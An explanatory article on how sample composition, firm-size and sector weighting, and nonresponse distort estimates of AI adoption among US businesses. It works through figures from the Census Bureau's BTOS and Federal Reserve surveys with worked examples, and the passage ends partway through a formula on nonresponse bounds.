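# Correcting for unrepresentative samples when measuring how far AI has spread through an economy

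## What AI adoption figures measure and how samples distort them

Statistics on AI adoption estimate how many businesses or workers use artificial intelligence. Statistical agencies, central banks, payment companies and AI developers publish them, and economists use them to study AI's effect on productivity and jobs. Researchers almost always observe only some firms or workers and infer the rest, so an adoption rate depends on whom they observed as well as how far AI has spread.

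US estimates of AI adoption in late 2025 vary widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared three surveys for the Federal Reserve Board. The Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which the US Census Bureau sends to businesses every two weeks, found that about 18% of firms used AI in December. In the Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey of individuals, about 41% of workers said in November that they used generative AI (which produces text, images, audio or video on request) for their jobs. The Survey of Business Uncertainty, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's panel of senior executives, produced an estimate of 78% for the same month.

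These percentages have different denominators. An adoption rate is the share of firms, or of employment, that counts as using AI under a stated definition and period. The 18% is firm-weighted, so a bakery with three staff counts as much as a bank with 30,000. The 78% is employment-weighted, so each firm counts in proportion to its number of employees. The weighting alone makes a large difference. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found in BTOS data from the winter of 2025–26 that 18% of firms used AI but that those firms accounted for 32% of employment.

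An employment-weighted rate is easy to misread as the share of workers who use AI. If a bank with 30,000 employees buys a chatbot for 500 analysts, all 30,000 count as working at an adopter. The New York Fed found that, among firms using AI, only 17% of workers used it at the median service firm and 7% at the median manufacturer.

*Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace* (Crane, Green and Soto, 2025) reviewed 16 surveys and found work-related adoption rates from about 5% to 40% as of mid-2024. Surveys of firms covered that whole range, while surveys of workers ranged from 20% to 40%. Differences in measurement explained part of the variation, and every series long enough to show a trend rose quickly. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag, 2026) reports an even wider range among business estimates for 2025, from 9% to 78%. The official American rate has since risen slightly, to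 just over 21% of firms in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's account of a Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper.

### Populations, lists and samples

The target population is the group that a statistic should describe, and it is made up of firms, establishments or workers. The Census Bureau's *Statistics of U.S. Businesses Methodology* defines an establishment as a single physical location where business takes place. A supermarket chain with 400 stores and a head office is therefore one firm and 401 establishments. If only the head office uses AI, the chain has one adopter out of one firm, but one out of 401 establishments.

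Statisticians draw a sample from a sampling frame, which is a list of the units. For American businesses, the frame usually comes from the Business Register, the Census Bureau's master list. The register contained about 5 million employers with one location, 160,000 with several, and 21 million businesses with no employees, according to the National Academies' *Reengineering the Census Bureau's Annual Economic Surveys* (2018).

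In a probability sample, every unit on the frame has a known, non-zero chance of selection. A unit's design weight is one divided by that chance. Suppose an agency draws one in ten small shops and one in two large retailers. Each small shop in the sample then represents ten small shops, and each large retailer represents two. Without the weights, large retailers would have five times the influence they should relative to small shops.

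A convenience sample consists of whoever a researcher happens to observe, such as the business customers of a card company. Nobody drew these firms from a list, so they have no design weights. The US Administration for Children and Families, ACF (2024), calls the probability of taking part in such a sample "unknown (and unknowable)". Analysts can estimate it, but only under strong assumptions.

Even a perfect probability sample usually differs slightly from the population because it contains only some of the units. This sampling error tends to shrink as the sample grows. Its typical size is called the standard error, which is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a simple random sample of *n* firms in which a share *p* use AI. BTOS had about 20,000 responses per round in late 2025, so its standard error at an adoption rate of 18% is roughly 0.3 percentage points. The Atlanta Fed had 1,032 responses, so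 its standard error at 78% is about 1.3 points. Real survey designs are more complicated than this formula assumes, but sampling error cannot explain the 60-point gap between the two estimates.

A small standard error does not guarantee accuracy. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) cautions that standard errors leave out systematic bias. Estimates from a payroll company's millions of records have almost no sampling error, but the company's clients may be quite unlike other employers.

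### Four sources of error

Survey researchers commonly sort the remaining errors into coverage, nonresponse and measurement errors. The World Association for Public Opinion Research (WAPOR) takes this scheme from the methodologist Robert Groves. Commercial data also require a category for self-selection.

Coverage error arises when part of the target population has no chance of entering the sample. For example, BTOS should describe a design studio that hired its first employee in 2024, but the Census Bureau could not have picked that studio for the sample in use from July 2025 to July 2026, because it drew that sample from the 2023 register. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found in four countries that younger firms use AI more, so leaving out new firms matters. Weights can make slightly older studios stand in for the new ones, but this works only as well as the two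 groups resemble each other. Weights cannot correct for a group with no members in the sample, such as businesses without employees in BTOS. The Census Bureau excludes these businesses on purpose, so their absence becomes an error only when someone quotes the 18% as the rate for all of the roughly 26 million businesses on the register.

Nonresponse biases estimates of AI adoption when the decision to answer is related to AI. About 10% of businesses, some 117,000 in all, responded to the AI supplement that the Census Bureau attached to BTOS in the winter of 2025–26, according to Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026). If 180 of 1,000 similar-sized engineering firms use AI, and 15% of the users answer but only 10% of the others, the agency receives 27 replies from users and 82 from non-users, and estimates adoption at 25% instead of 18%. Weighting engineering firms up to their proper number doesn't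 correct this, since users and non-users get the same weight. Weights do help if engineering firms simply answer more often than restaurants, because the agency knows how many of each there are. In *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses*, Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues (2025) note that nonresponse can become non-random because respondents may misunderstand the language that describes a new technology.

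Self-selection occurs when firms enter the data by buying a product. Suppose a software company opens an account with an online expense service, while a family roofing business keeps using its bank card. Only the software company appears in the service's records, and the liking for new tools that led it to sign up probably makes it an AI user too. Weighting by size and sector can restore roofers to their true share of the economy, but the few roofers who did open an account are likely to be unusual among roofers, and weighting makes their habits count for more in the estimate. The remaining differences between sampled and unsampled firms of the same size and sector can be called residual selection. *Who Uses AI?* (2026), a study of chatbot data, makes the same point about occupations, where reweighting removes only the selection visible in occupation shares.

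Measurement error concerns what a question or record captures, whoever is in the sample. A furniture maker that uses a chatbot only to write advertisements would have answered no when BTOS asked about AI "in producing goods or services". Since November 2025 the question has covered any business function, so the same firm would answer yes. The measured rate rose from about 10% to 17% when the question changed, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). Weighting cannot correct this kind of error, because even a census of every firm would have counted the furniture maker as a non-user if it had used the old question.

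### Where the figures come from and who is missing

Official business surveys draw probability samples from a register. Besides BTOS, the Census Bureau runs the Annual Business Survey, which goes to between 300,000 and 850,000 firms and has room for longer questions, but its results are about two years old when they appear. BTOS excludes farms, railroads, government and businesses without employees. Eurostat coordinates a comparable survey across 32 countries that excludes firms with fewer than ten employees. In the United States, that rule would remove well over half of all employer firms, since 57% have fewer than five employees.

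Executive panels are much smaller, but they reach people who should know their company's plans. The Atlanta Fed finds candidates in commercial and public lists, recruits them by telephone and does not pay them. Such panels miss the executives who decline and often many small firms. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) uses a quarterly German survey of company decision-makers in which the median firm has 38 employees and the average 173, and it warns that large firms are over-represented. Some panels correct for this with weights. The *AI Survey Appendix* to a survey of American finance chiefs, published by the Richmond Fed, describes weights that match the respondents to the census distribution of firms by sector and size.

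Worker surveys pick up AI use that employers may not know about. *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) studies the tasks people give to AI using the Real-Time Population Survey, which typically gets 5,000 to 6,000 responses to its AI questions. That sample excludes people who never join online surveys. Workers may also overlook AI built into ordinary software, which is a measurement problem.

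Card-spending data show which businesses pay for AI. In the best-known American series, from the expense-management company Ramp, 48% of its business customers were paying for AI in February 2026. The series excludes businesses that are not Ramp customers, and customers that use only free tools appear as non-users. Payroll records, such as those of the American processor ADP, cover enough workers for researchers to follow narrow groups, such as young software developers. They omit the self-employed and employers that handle payroll some other way. They also don't record AI use, so researchers give each occupation an exposure score, which measures how far AI could do, or is doing, its tasks.

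Chatbot logs record use directly and in detail, but they omit non-users and the customers of rival products, and they don't show how many firms they leave out. The sample also depends on the product, because consumer and business accounts at the same AI developer attract different people. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) matched ChatGPT Enterprise accounts to public companies and found that the top 5% of firms by revenue within an industry were 11.3 percentage points more likely to adopt. The study doesn't cover start-ups or small private firms, where the relationship between revenue and adoption could be quite different.

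Registers come closest to a full list, though they omit businesses that the authorities have not yet recorded. Their main gap is that they generally record size, sector and location but not AI use. They are useful as sampling frames, as sources of known totals, and for record linkage, which joins records about the same firm or worker from different sources.

### Levels, trends and job effects

The same skewed sample can be badly wrong about how many firms use AI but nearly right about growth, and whether it is right about jobs depends on separate factors. In a hypothetical economy that illustrates this, one firm in ten is technology-minded, but half the firms in the sample are.

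| | Rate among technology-minded firms | Rate among other firms | True rate | Rate in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 60% | 10% | 15% | 35% |
| Year 2 | 80% | 15% | 21.5% | 47.5% |
| Year 3 | 84% | 30% | 35.4% | 57% |

The error in the measured level of adoption is the excess share of technology-minded firms in the sample times the gap between their adoption rate and that of other firms. In year 1, that is 0.4 × 50 percentage points, or 20 points.

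If adoption had then risen by five points among both kinds of firm, the sample would have shown the correct five-point rise despite its wrong level. In the table, adoption rises at different speeds in the two groups. Between years 1 and 2, the sample shows a rise of 12.5 points when the true rise is 6.5, because the enthusiasts are pulling ahead. The next year it shows a rise of 9.5 points when the true rise is 13.9, because the enthusiasts have little room left to grow and the other firms are catching up. So a convenience sample can exaggerate the early spread of a technology and understate the later spread. It can also show a trend when no firm has changed its behavior. If the technology-minded share of the sample drifted from 50% to 60% after year 1, the measured rate would climb from 35% to 40% even if every firm stayed the same.

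Growth in percent can also mislead because it depends on the starting level. In Allen's comparison, the BTOS rate grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, and work use in the Real-Time Population Survey grew by 31% in the year to November. But the BTOS rate rose by only 3.9 percentage points, while work use in the other survey rose by 9.7.

Estimates of AI's effect on jobs come from comparing firms or workers with one another, so an error in the adoption rate need not bias them. Suppose adopting AI cuts junior jobs by 3% at every firm that adopts it. A sound comparison of adopters with similar non-adopters in the skewed sample would find 3%, even though the sample's adoption rate is 20 points too high. If the cut is instead 6% at technology-minded firms and 1% at the rest, and every firm has the same number of junior jobs, the year 1 figures give an average effect of 5.3% among adopters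 in the sample, but 3% among all adopters in the economy.

Whether a company stays in a sample can also depend on the outcome being measured. If companies that shrink or close drop their payroll provider, its records miss the job losses that a researcher wants to count. Published estimates of AI's effects vary. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reports that American companies adopting AI cut junior hiring by 13%, while Danish studies found effects smaller than 1%. The two countries have different labor markets, and the studies used different methods as well as different samples, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from selection.

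Job estimates from company surveys leave out companies that have not opened yet, because a sampling frame can list only existing ones, and more replies would not fix this gap. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expect AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, but that figure excludes any jobs AI creates at future companies.

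## How firm size and sector mix change the adoption rate

Large American firms use AI more often than small ones, and software publishers use it far more often than restaurants. An unweighted sample with too many large firms or software publishers therefore overstates adoption. Anyone who knows a sample's mix of firms, and roughly how common AI is in each kind, can estimate how much of a surprising adoption rate comes from the mix.

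### The composition formula

Divide all firms into cells, such as size classes. Let *Pᵢ* be the share of firms that belong to cell *i*, and *rᵢ* the adoption rate in that cell. The overall adoption rate is each cell's share times its rate, added up over all cells:

*R* = Σ *Pᵢ* × *rᵢ*

A sample has its own shares, *Sᵢ*. If the sampled firms in each cell are typical of that cell, the unweighted sample gives Σ *Sᵢ* × *rᵢ*. The difference between that figure and the true rate is the composition bias:

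composition bias = Σ (*Sᵢ* − *Pᵢ*) × *rᵢ*

For year 1 of the earlier example with technology-minded firms, the formula gives (0.5 − 0.1) × 60 + (0.5 − 0.9) × 10 = 20 percentage points.

Composition bias arises only when the sample is skewed and adoption rates differ between cells. If the sample shares match the population shares, every bracket is zero. If every cell has the same adoption rate, the brackets sum to zero because both sets of shares add up to 100%.

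Leaving a group of firms out of a sample barely changes the measured adoption rate if that group uses AI at almost exactly the average rate, as the smallest American firms did in the autumn of 2026. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, a post on his software blog, averaged six BTOS surveys ending on October 4 and found that 23.3% of firms with fewer than five employees used AI. The national rate over the same six surveys also averages 23.3%, according to the table of Census figures in the consultancy Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. A survey that left out these tiny firms would have missed more than half of all firms and still found a rate of about 23%. This match is a coincidence, and the same omission would bias the estimate if the rate among tiny firms moved away from the average.

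### A worked example by firm size

Allen compared the size distribution of American firms with that of the Atlanta Fed's executive survey. The table combines the share of firms in each size group with the BTOS adoption rates that Willison averaged.

| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Share of executive sample | Adoption rate, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 38.2% | 22.6% |
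| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 14.9% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 19.5% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 27.4% | 40.7% |

The inputs have different dates. The population shares come from Bureau of Labor Statistics data published in 2025, the executives in the sample answered in November 2025, and the adoption rates are about a year newer. The 22.6% is a plain average of the rates for four smaller classes, the same method Allen used.

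Multiplying each adoption rate by the share of firms gives the firm-weighted rate:

0.95 × 22.6 + 0.026 × 27.9 + 0.015 × 33.5 + 0.009 × 40.7 = 23.1%

Weighting the adoption rates by share of employment instead of share of firms gives an overall rate of about 34%. Applying the same adoption rates to the executive survey's unweighted mix of respondents gives 30.5%.

That last figure overestimates the firm-weighted rate by 7.4 points. Having too few firms with fewer than 50 employees lowers the estimate by 12.8 points, while having too many in the three larger classes raises it by 3.4, 6.0 and 10.8 points. The BTOS respondents were much closer to the population in size, with 89.6% in the smallest class and 2.2% in the largest. Their mix would give an unweighted rate of 23.6%, an error of half a point.

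The calculated rate of 23.1% is also close to the published average of 23.3%. Most of the difference comes from the first row's plain average, which gives firms with one to four employees a quarter of the weight even though they make up about 60% of firms with fewer than 50.

The bias from the executive survey's size mix has grown. In September 2025, when BTOS still used its narrower question, adoption rates ranged from about 7% to 13% across size classes. The executive survey's mix moves 56.8% of the sample out of the smallest class, so with a 6-point range it could have inflated the rate by at most 0.568 × 6, or 3.4 points. Part of the increase in bias since then comes from the broader question, but the gap between large and small firms has also widened under the new wording. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December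 2025 and May 2026 AI use rose among firms with at least 20 employees and did not change significantly among smaller ones.

### Counting firms or counting employees

The firm-weighted rate suits questions about how widely AI has spread among businesses, such as whether small firms are falling behind or how many customers an AI vendor has yet to win. The U.S. Census Bureau (2025) counted about 5.9 million employer firms in 2023, so a rate of 23% means roughly 1.4 million of them use AI.

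The employment-weighted rate is suited to questions about how much of the workforce AI could reach through employers. Allen treats this rate from the executive survey as an upper bound on access to AI tools at work.

The firm-weighted rate depends mostly on small firms and the employment-weighted rate on large ones. In the worked example, firms with 250 or more employees make up 1.6% of adopters but employ two-thirds of adopters' workers. If every firm of that size adopted AI, the firm-weighted rate would rise by half a percentage point, while the employment-weighted rate would double to about 68%. If adoption instead rose by ten points among firms with fewer than 50 employees, the firm-weighted rate would rise by 9.5 points and the employment-weighted rate by 2.7.

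The gap between firm-weighted and employment-weighted adoption rates is older than generative AI. In *AI Adoption in America*, McElheran, Li and colleagues (2023) used a Census Bureau survey of 850,000 firms to study five technologies, including machine learning and voice recognition, in 2017. Fewer than 6% of firms used any of them, but the employment-weighted rate was just over 18%. For the winter of 2025–26, Bonney and colleagues found that 18% of firms used AI, with an employment-weighted rate of 32%. The surveys defined AI differently, so these figures don't show how much adoption grew.

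The worked example probably understates the employment-weighted rate for autumn 2026. It applies one adoption rate to every firm with at least 250 employees, so a manufacturer with 300 employees counts as much as a retailer with 300,000. An exact calculation would also weight firms by employment within each class. The winter figures suggest that this weighting matters. Only around 30% of firms in the largest class used AI then, and the other classes had lower rates, so no average of the class rates could have reached the 32% that Bonney and colleagues found. Adoption must have been higher among the very largest firms than among those with just over 250 employees.

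*Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) shows the same pattern in earlier BTOS responses, from September 2023 to February 2024. About 7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, and these AI users employed about 9% of the workers in that size class. If the same ratio held in autumn 2026, the employment-weighted rate would be about 41% instead of 34%. This adjustment is rough because the 7% and 9% are rounded.

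Firm size and weighting explain less than half of the gap between the BTOS adoption rate of 18% and the executive survey's 78%. Allen thinks that the surveys' different size distributions, combined with higher adoption at large firms, account for a considerable share of it. But the employment-weighted BTOS rate is 32%, still 46 points below the executive survey's figure, so weighting closes only about a quarter of the gap. The executive survey's equal-weighted rate, which counts each respondent once, was 69.4%. Even with the higher BTOS rates of autumn 2026, a sample made up entirely of firms with 250 or more employees would reach only 40.7%. The rest of the gap must come from differences between firms of similar size, or from who answered and what the surveys asked them.

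### Differences between sectors

Adoption varies even more by sector than by size. In the last four BTOS surveys of 2025, Allen found average rates of 37% in information (which includes software publishing and telecommunications), about 33% in professional services and 30% in finance. The rate was 24% in real estate, 13% in wholesale trade, and 8% in accommodation and food services. In manufacturing it was about 12%, judging by the jump Allen reports when the question changed. The ranking was similar in May 2026, when the U.S. Census Bureau put information at 39.7%, finance at 33.9% and retail trade at around 14%.

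The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which uses the national BTOS figures for its comparisons by size and sector, also finds that adoption differs less between size classes than between industries. By the formula, moving ten percent of a sample from restaurants and hotels to information firms raises the measured rate by 2.9 points, compared with 1.8 points for moving ten percent from firms with fewer than 50 employees to firms with at least 250. A survey that recruits through technology conferences could therefore be badly wrong even if its mix of firm sizes matched the economy's.

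Sector labels are also coarse. Professional services include law firms, advertising agencies, engineers and computer consultants, while drug companies count as manufacturers. Within health care, Kent Applied found that nursing and residential care facilities used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services. A sample with the right share of health care businesses can still give a wrong rate for the sector if most of them are doctors' offices.

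The BTOS sector rates exclude companies that operate in more than one sector because the survey data don't show which part of such a company uses AI, as Bonney and colleagues explained in 2024. These companies still count in the national rate and the rates by size. A large conglomerate that makes appliances and sells insurance, for example, would count toward the 40.7% for large firms but not toward the manufacturing or finance rate. The sector rates therefore describe only firms that operate in a single sector, and combining them with the formula doesn't quite reproduce the national rate.

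### Why size and sector must be taken together

Industry does not fully explain why large firms adopt AI more often. *How Organizations Use AI* found that public companies in the top quarter by revenue were 6.9 percentage points more likely than others to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise. When the study ranked companies only against others in the same industry and year, the difference was 7.2 points, so correcting a sample for sector alone would leave this size effect in place.

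The size effect also differs between sectors. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) scored America's largest listed companies on AI adoption and compared their headcounts from 2016 to 2025. In the technology sector, the most advanced adopters had much larger workforces than the rest. Outside that sector, average headcount was about the same at every level of adoption. Because all of these companies are large, the comparison cannot show whether the same pattern holds between small and large firms.

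Bonney and colleagues found the highest rates among very large firms in information, professional services and finance. In the winter of 2025–26, 50% to 60% of these firms used AI, or 60% to 70% with employment weights. These rates are well above the 30% to 37% for the three sectors as a whole. The executive survey's result of 69.4% is unusual, since even a sample of only these firms would have had a lower equal-weighted rate.

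Adoption rates cause confusion when they aren't clearly labeled. For example, the summary on a poster by Bonney and colleagues gives rates of 51% for information, 54% for professional services and 52% for finance, without mentioning firm size or weighting. These rates make sense if they cover only very large firms or are weighted by employment, but they would contradict Allen's figures from the same survey if they were firm-weighted rates for whole sectors.

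Because the effect of firm size on adoption differs between sectors, a sample can have the right proportions of large firms and of each sector and still give the wrong adoption rate. In the following hypothetical economy, 20% of firms are large and 20% are software firms. The sample matches both proportions, but too many of its large firms are in software.

| Kind of firm | Adoption rate | Share of firms | Share of sample |
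|---|---|---|---|
| Large software firms | 70% | 5% | 15% |
| Small software firms | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Large restaurant firms | 15% | 15% | 5% |
| Small restaurant firms | 10% | 65% | 75% |

The true adoption rate is 16.75%, but the sample gives 20.25%. Large firms' adoption rate is 40 percentage points higher than small firms' in software, but only 5 points higher in restaurants. Large software firms' share of the sample is 10 percentage points too high, so the sample overstates adoption by 0.10 × (40 − 5), or 3.5 points. The error would be zero if the gap between large and small firms were the same in both sectors.

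Separate tables for size and sector would not reveal this problem, but the Census Bureau also publishes BTOS results for each combination of sector and size class, which allow a direct check. Some combinations contain few large firms, so their results have large sampling errors. The same combinations can serve as cells for corrective weights.

In 2023–24, firms with one to four employees used AI more than firms with 5 to 99, so adoption was U-shaped across the size classes. The pattern weakened after the survey question changed. In autumn 2026, the rate was 23.3% for the smallest firms, 21.1% for firms with five to nine employees and 22.1% for those with 10 to 19. Young firms are often small and use AI more, which may explain the higher rate among the smallest firms. If so, a sample of long-established small businesses would understate adoption among small firms even if it had the right number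 of firms in every size class.

### How counting any use favors large firms

Part of the size gap may come from the definition of an adopter. BTOS counts a firm as an adopter if it used AI in any of its business functions during the past two weeks. A firm with more employees has more chances to meet that standard, even if each employee is no more likely to use AI than an employee at a smaller firm.

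Suppose every worker in the economy has a 5% chance of using AI, independently of everyone else, and a firm counts as an adopter if at least one of its workers uses it. The chance that a firm with *n* workers is an adopter is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 19% for a firm with four workers, 64% for one with 20, 92% for one with 50, and nearly 100% for one with 250. The adoption rate would therefore rise with firm size even though workers at large and small firms are equally likely to use AI.

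The actual adoption rate rises much less steeply with firm size, from about 23% at the smallest firms to 41% at those with at least 250 employees. If workers adopted AI independently, a 41% rate at a firm with 250 people would mean that each had only about a 0.2% chance of using it, which is far too low to explain adoption at small firms. Workers at the same firm share managers, software and rules, so AI users tend to cluster in certain firms. The person who fills in the survey may also not know that a colleague uses a chatbot, or may not count it as use by the business. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function, and some firms had only one of these kinds of use. The calculation therefore shows that the definition of adoption tends to produce higher rates at larger firms, but not how much of the observed gap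 this explains.

Job advertisements are a more extreme case. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, counts a firm as an adopter if at least one of its postings mentions AI. In 2025, that included 1.3% of firms in the bottom third by size and 49.9% of those in the top 1%. Indeed measured size by the number of postings, so the firms it ranked as largest automatically had the most chances to mention AI. If each posting had a 1% chance of mentioning AI, a firm with two postings would count as an adopter about 2% of the time, and a firm with 70 would count about half the time.

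Indeed also measured the share of each adopter's job postings that mentioned AI, which averaged more than 40% by late 2025. Small adopters can push this average up, because a firm whose only posting mentions AI scores 100%. *How Organizations Use AI* likewise found that larger companies were more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise but used it less per employee.

Neither the firm-weighted nor the employment-weighted rate measures intensity of use, so neither changes when a law firm with 1,000 employees goes from ten AI users to 800. Many adopters use AI only lightly. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of firms using AI did so in three or fewer of the 15 business functions listed in the survey. In the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 69% of firms used AI, but the executives surveyed used it themselves for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

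## How official business surveys draw and weight their samples

A statistical agency can prevent much of the distortion from size and sector because it chooses which firms to ask and knows the size, sector and location of those that don't reply. To estimate an adoption rate, the agency lists businesses from a register, divides the list into groups, draws firms from each group at known rates, and weights the answers to represent the whole list. The Census Bureau follows these steps for BTOS, but it doesn't sample large firms at higher rates, and only about one firm in ten answers.

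### From the register to the sample

Each year the Census Bureau builds the BTOS frame from the Business Register, removing businesses that newer records show have closed or fall outside the survey's scope.

The Bureau then divides the frame into strata, groups that it samples separately. A BTOS stratum is usually one sector in one state, such as construction in Ohio. Stratification ensures that Ohio's builders get their proper share of the sample, which a simple random draw would give them only on average. It also reduces sampling error, though not by much for a yes-or-no question. If half of an economy's firms were in information, with 37% using AI, and half were restaurants and hotels, with 8% using it, the standard error would be 1.3 percentage points for a simple random sample of 1,000 firms and 1.2 points for a stratified sample of the same size.

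In BTOS, the Bureau sorts the firms in each stratum by metropolitan area and annual payroll, then draws firms at regular intervals down the list. Taking every fifth firm from a list sorted by payroll, for example, produces a sample with roughly the right mix of small and large payrolls, even though BTOS has no strata for firm size.

Many business surveys give large firms a higher chance of selection and always include the very largest, so each of those represents only itself. The Census Bureau's BTOS doesn't do this, as Bonney and colleagues pointed out in 2024, but draws the same percentage from every stratum. *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Supporting Statement B* (2024), the Bureau's filing to the White House budget office, puts the sample at 1.2 million out of about 5.8 million employer businesses. A retailer with 300,000 employees therefore has the same one-in-five chance of selection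 as a corner shop.

The monthly employment survey of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), by contrast, over-represents larger employers. In *How representative is ADP employment data?*, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson reports that employers with fewer than 50 workers make up less than 3% of the BLS sample, although they account for 43.9% of private employment. Brynjolfsson helps to produce a rival employment report from the payroll company ADP.

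### The Horvitz–Thompson estimator

Unequal chances of selection do no harm if the agency knows them. Let *yᵢ* be 1 if firm *i* uses AI and 0 if it doesn't, and let *πᵢ* be the firm's chance of selection. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator of the number of firms using AI is a sum over the sampled firms:

*Ŷ* = Σ *yᵢ* / *πᵢ*

Each selected firm has a design weight of 1/*πᵢ*, where *πᵢ* is its probability of selection. A firm with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts ten times when it is selected, so on average it counts once. The estimator is therefore right on average, whatever the selection probabilities, as long as none of them is zero and every selected firm answers.

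Suppose a town has 1,000 small firms of ten employees each and ten large firms of 1,000 employees each. An agency samples 100 of the small firms and all ten large ones. It finds 15 AI users among the small firms and six among the large. The estimated number of adopters is 15 × 10 + 6 × 1 = 156, or 15.4% of the town's 1,010 firms. Without weights, the estimate would be 21 of 110 firms, or 19.1%.

To estimate the employment-weighted rate, the agency replaces each 1 with the firm's number of employees. Small adopters then represent 15 × 10 × 10 = 1,500 workers and large adopters 6,000, together 37.5% of the town's 20,000 workers. If the agency had also sampled one in ten of the large firms, it would have drawn only one, and the employment-weighted rate would have depended on that firm's answer.

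| Large firms in the sample | Firm-weighted estimate | Employment-weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 15.4% | 37.5% |
| One, which uses AI | 15.8% | 57.5% |
| One, which doesn't use AI | 14.9% | 7.5% |

Both designs are right on average, since the single large firm has a 60% chance of being an AI user. But the proportional design, which BTOS uses, gives a stable estimate only for the share of firms. Its estimate of the share of employment can be off by 20 or 30 points in a sample this small. The BTOS sample is far larger, so its employment-weighted rates have the same problem to a lesser degree.

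The Census Bureau calculates its published percentages by dividing the weighted number of firms that answered "yes" by the weighted number that answered the question. Firms that tick "do not know" are included in the denominator, so they lower the adoption rate just as firms that answer "no" do.

### Businesses outside the frame

The largest group outside BTOS is the register's 21 million businesses without employees, which outnumber employers by more than three to one. BTOS provides no evidence about how many of them use AI. If 23% of employers used AI, the rate for both groups together would be about 15% with 13% of businesses without employees using it, and about 31% with 33% using it.

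The Bureau also leaves out crop and livestock farms, religious organizations, investment funds and trusts, households that employ staff, and businesses with receipts below $1,000. The BTOS figures for the sector with "agriculture" in its name therefore cover only forestry, fishing, hunting and services to farmers.

Until September 2023, the survey also excluded businesses with more than one location. These businesses are a small share of the total but provide most of the country's employment, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Supporting Statement A* (2025). The Bureau added them in the same month it began asking about AI, so the AI series has always included them.

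### Adjusting for firms that do not answer

The Bureau divides the 1.2 million firms into six panels of about 200,000 and invites one panel every two weeks, so each firm gets an invitation every 12 weeks. Each firm is invited four or five times before the Bureau replaces the whole sample. Participation is voluntary, and about 20,000 firms answered per round in late 2025.

The Bureau sends the first invitation by email, or by letter if it has no email address for the firm. It sends later invitations only by email. After the first round, it may therefore be unable to contact firms that never supplied an email address, and these firms may be less inclined to use AI.

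To make the respondents stand for the whole panel, the Bureau raises their weights within cells. The first set of cells combines state with three size classes: up to four employees, 5 to 19, and 20 or more. The adjustment factor in each cell is

(sum of design weights of all sampled firms) / (sum of design weights of the firms that answered)

Suppose a state's panel contains 5,000 firms with up to four employees, of which 400 answer, and 600 firms with at least 20 employees, of which 90 answer. Dividing the number of firms by the number of respondents gives factors of 12.5 and 6.7. Multiplying these by a design weight of about 4.8 means that each small respondent represents about 60 firms and each larger one about 32. The Bureau then calculates a second factor in the same way for each combination of sector and size, starting from the weights the first factor produced.

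Using a separate cell for every combination of state, sector and size would correct for more, but the nearly 3,000 cells would average only about seven answers each, and the weights would vary widely from round to round. The Bureau therefore accepts that the two factors miss some differences in response. For example, they don't correct for the shortfall if software firms in California answer unusually rarely compared with both software firms elsewhere and other Californian firms.

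The top size cell is also broad, since a firm with 25 employees gets the same adjustment as one with 25,000 in the same state and sector. This has a fairly small effect on the estimates. In Allen's figures, firms with at least 250 employees make up 18% of firms with 50 or more employees but 21% of the BTOS answers from that group. At the adoption rates of autumn 2026, that excess would raise the rate for firms with 50 or more employees by 0.4 points and the national firm-weighted rate by only 0.02 points. An employment-weighted rate calculated with the same weights would rise by about half a point.

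As with composition bias, adjusting for a characteristic helps only if it is related to both answering and the outcome. *Survey Statistics* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, discusses a case in which the BLS did not find that establishment size contributed much to nonresponse bias in its jobs figures, although large firms were over-represented. The post cites work by the statisticians Little and Vartivarian showing that adjusting for a characteristic unrelated to the outcome can make estimates noisier without making them more accurate. The case for adjusting AI adoption estimates for firm size is clear, because large firms are more likely both to answer and to adopt AI.

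Many surveys end by scaling the weights to match independent totals, such as the number of firms in each sector. The last step in BTOS is the nonresponse adjustment, which weights respondents to match the drawn sample. Because BTOS draws 1.2 million firms in fixed proportion from the register, the two methods should give similar results.

### What a response rate of 10% permits

A survey with a 10% response rate puts only loose limits on the AI adoption rate unless we assume something about the firms that don't answer. If a share *r* of firms responds and a share *p* of respondents uses AI, the true adoption rate can be as low as *rp*, if no nonrespondents use AI, and as high as *rp* + (1 − *r*), if all of them do. With *r* = 10% and *p* = 18%, these worst-case bounds are 1.8% and 91.8%. The distance between them is always 1 − *r*, so it would still be 40 points with a 60% response rate,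 and drawing a larger sample wouldn't narrow it.

The published 18% therefore depends on an assumption that nonrespondents use AI as often as respondents of the same size in the same state and sector, apart from the gap described above. Nobody should believe this exactly, but the extremes are hardly more plausible. A useful middle course is to suppose that AI users are *k* times as likely to answer as similar non-users. In the earlier example of engineering firms, *k* was 1.5. The true rate is then

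*p* / (*p* + *k*(1 − *p*))

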